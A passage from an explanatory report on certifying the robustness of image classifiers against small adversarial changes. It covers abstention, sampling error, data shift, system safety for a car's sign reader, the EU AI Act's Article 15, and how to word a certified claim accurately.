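The theorem also assumes that natural inputs with different true labels are at least 2ε apart, but the proof does not use this assumption separately. For images, it follows from the assumption in step 3, because two such inputs less than 2ε apart would have a midpoint within ε of both, and that midpoint would need two true labels. Mangal and colleagues cite evidence that standard datasets meet the separation condition. The condition is less plausible in tasks such as predicting whether loan applicants will repay, because two applicants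 with almost identical records can have different outcomes.

#### What an abstaining system keeps

The theorem does not directly apply to a system that abstains, because an attacker can alter a certified input so that the system abstains on it.

The first limit is that the share of inputs with wrong certified answers is at most the bare model's ordinary error rate, for any attack within ε that leaves the true label unchanged. Any certified answer to an altered input is the answer the bare model would have given to the original, so it can be wrong only when the bare model was wrong about the original.

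The second limit is that, with the Lipschitz check, the system still answers correctly on at least the share of inputs that count towards VRA at 2ε.

If an attacker can change every CIFAR-10 image by up to 36/255, LipNeXt without abstention is still right on at least 81.7% of images. If it abstains whenever certification at that radius fails, it is guaranteed to be right on only 68.6% and wrong on at most 7.3%. An operator who quoted 81.7% for the abstaining system would overstate how many correct answers it is guaranteed to give.

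#### Sampling error

The theorem concerns VRA over the whole population of inputs, while the developer measures it on a test set. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from its true value. With n test inputs, there is a probability of at least 1 − η that

true VRA ≥ measured VRA − √(ln(1/η)/(2n)).

For 95% confidence, η is 0.05, and the allowance is 1.2 percentage points with 10,000 test inputs, 3.9 with 1,000 and 5.5 with 500. With the 1.2-point allowance, LipNeXt's measured 81.7% supports a claim of at least 80.5%. Mangal and colleagues note that randomised smoothing is so slow that researchers usually test it on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images. Those results come from 500 images, so they need the 5.5-point allowance.

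The allowance must also grow if the developer uses the test set to choose among networks, because the best score of several is partly luck. By the union bound, a developer who tests 20 networks and releases the best should replace η with η/20. With 10,000 inputs, this raises the allowance from 1.2 points to 1.7.

### What survives a shift in the data?

The guarantee for each answer holds under any shift in the data, because its proof does not depend on where inputs come from. If the car crosses a border and encounters a sign that was not in the training data, the system may certify a label for it. The certificate is valid because the label is the same for every image within ε, but the label may be meaningless.

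Accuracy, VRA and the abstention rate can all change in deployment. Suppose 90% of live images resemble the test set and 10% come from new conditions, such as heavy fog. If the model gives no certified correct answers in the fog, a VRA of 81.7% could fall to 73.5%.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude from their backdoor experiments that even a small shift can make test-set guarantees irrelevant, which they give as a reason to certify inputs at inference time. Their reasoning holds for robustness but not for correctness, since some of their poisoned networks gave mostly wrong answers without abstaining much more often. The operator therefore needs to label a sample of live inputs regularly and recalculate the rates.

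Certificates that hold only on average, such as those of Zargarbashi and colleagues, give weaker support for claims about a deployed system, because they depend on the original inputs resembling the calibration set. The calibration images must also be separate from the training images, because a network behaves differently on data it was trained on. Even when the original inputs do resemble the calibration set, the error rate for a given set can exceed the limit, because the guarantee averages over possible calibration sets.

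### Is the whole system safe?

A classifier is usually one part of a larger system, and Mangal and colleagues call the link between a robust model and a safe system relatively unexplored. They cite findings that safety proofs for camera-based systems give stronger guarantees when the classifier is more accurate, and that networks trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on inputs where they are locally robust. Certified answers may therefore be a better basis for a safety argument than uncertified ones.

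A safety argument also has to count the errors that certification leaves. For each input, the chance that the system misreads a sign is at most

P(wrong certified answer) + P(abstention) × P(fallback fails after an abstention).

Suppose the developer of the sign reader tests it with the Lipschitz check on 10,000 labelled images. The system answers 88% correctly and 2% wrongly, and abstains on 10%. The bare model's accuracy is 95%, and its VRA at 2ε is 80%. The fallback fails in 5% of the cases it receives.

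Without an attack, the system misreads 2% + 10% × 5% = 2.5% of signs. If an attacker changes every image by up to ε, the classifier misreads at most 5% of signs and reads at least 80% correctly. In the worst case, it abstains on the remaining 15%, and the system as a whole misreads 5% + 15% × 5% = 5.75% of signs. This assumes that the fallback does no worse on altered images, which the developer would have to test.

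Certifying how a car reads each sign helps with only one part of the argument that the car is safe, because a misread sign does not always cause a crash and a car can crash even after reading every sign correctly. The developer still has to show that the answer or abstention arrives in time, that the car responds properly to each, and that the fallback can handle an attack.

### Law and standards

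Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary says these systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, alongside data poisoning and model poisoning, and says technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. The article does not prescribe a norm, radius or certification method.

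The article, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A fallback for abstentions fits this description, but the article only permits fallbacks and does not require a certifier to trigger them. Lorenz and colleagues write that European guidelines and legislation adopt the combination of model, certifier and fallback, but that seems a generous reading of this article.

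Certification addresses only part of what Article 15 covers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) separates adversarial causes of unexpected outputs from natural ones, such as shifts in the data. A per-input certificate covers either kind of change to an input if the change is smaller than ε, but it does not cover larger natural shifts or tampering with the training data. A provider who declared only VRA would also omit the abstention rate and the accuracy of certified answers, both of which users need.

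These requirements do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed them, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into working procedures. Work on those European standards continues, so they may yet include more detail on how to measure robustness.

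In aviation, the ASTM F3269 standard that Hobbs and colleagues describe covers the architecture around an unverified component, including its monitors and backups. A certifier could serve as one monitor, but the aircraft would still need others to check its position and path.

### Is anyone using it?

The published evidence suggests per-input certification is still mainly a research method. In 2023, Mangal and colleagues wrote that certified defences were "not widely adopted", even though companies were deploying models that remained vulnerable to adversarial examples. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues wrote that significant challenges remained before operators could use certification meaningfully in real applications. In November 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues still described randomised smoothing as often requiring too much computation to deploy.

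Speed is becoming less of an obstacle for some tasks. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) certifies networks that label every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. The method builds Lipschitz limits into the network, and the paper reports that it is the first certified method for this task fast enough for real-time use. The tests use Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, which is closer to what a car needs than classifying single small pictures. This shows that the computation is feasible, but it is not evidence that any car uses the method.

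### A correctly worded claim

The developer of the sign reader can now describe what its tests and certificates support. Suppose ε is an ℓ2 size of 0.14. The claim about attacks uses two measured rates, the bare model's error rate of 5% and the VRA of 80% at 2ε. For both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound require an allowance of 1.4 points on each. The operator could then write:

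Whenever the system answers, it has proved that its network gives the same answer to every image within an ℓ2 distance of 0.14, measured where the image enters the network. The proof allows for rounding on the hardware we use. So if someone altered the image by no more than that distance, the network would have given the original the same answer. The proof does not show that the answer is correct or that nobody altered the image, and it does not cover larger changes, such as stickers. In tests on 10,000 labelled images, the system answered 90%, and 97.8% of those answers were correct. If someone altered every image by up to 0.14, the system would still answer at least 78.6% correctly and at most 6.4% wrongly. We have 95% confidence in these two limits for images like those in the test set, provided that such small alterations never change what a sign shows. When the system abstains, the car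 slows down and waits for the next frame.
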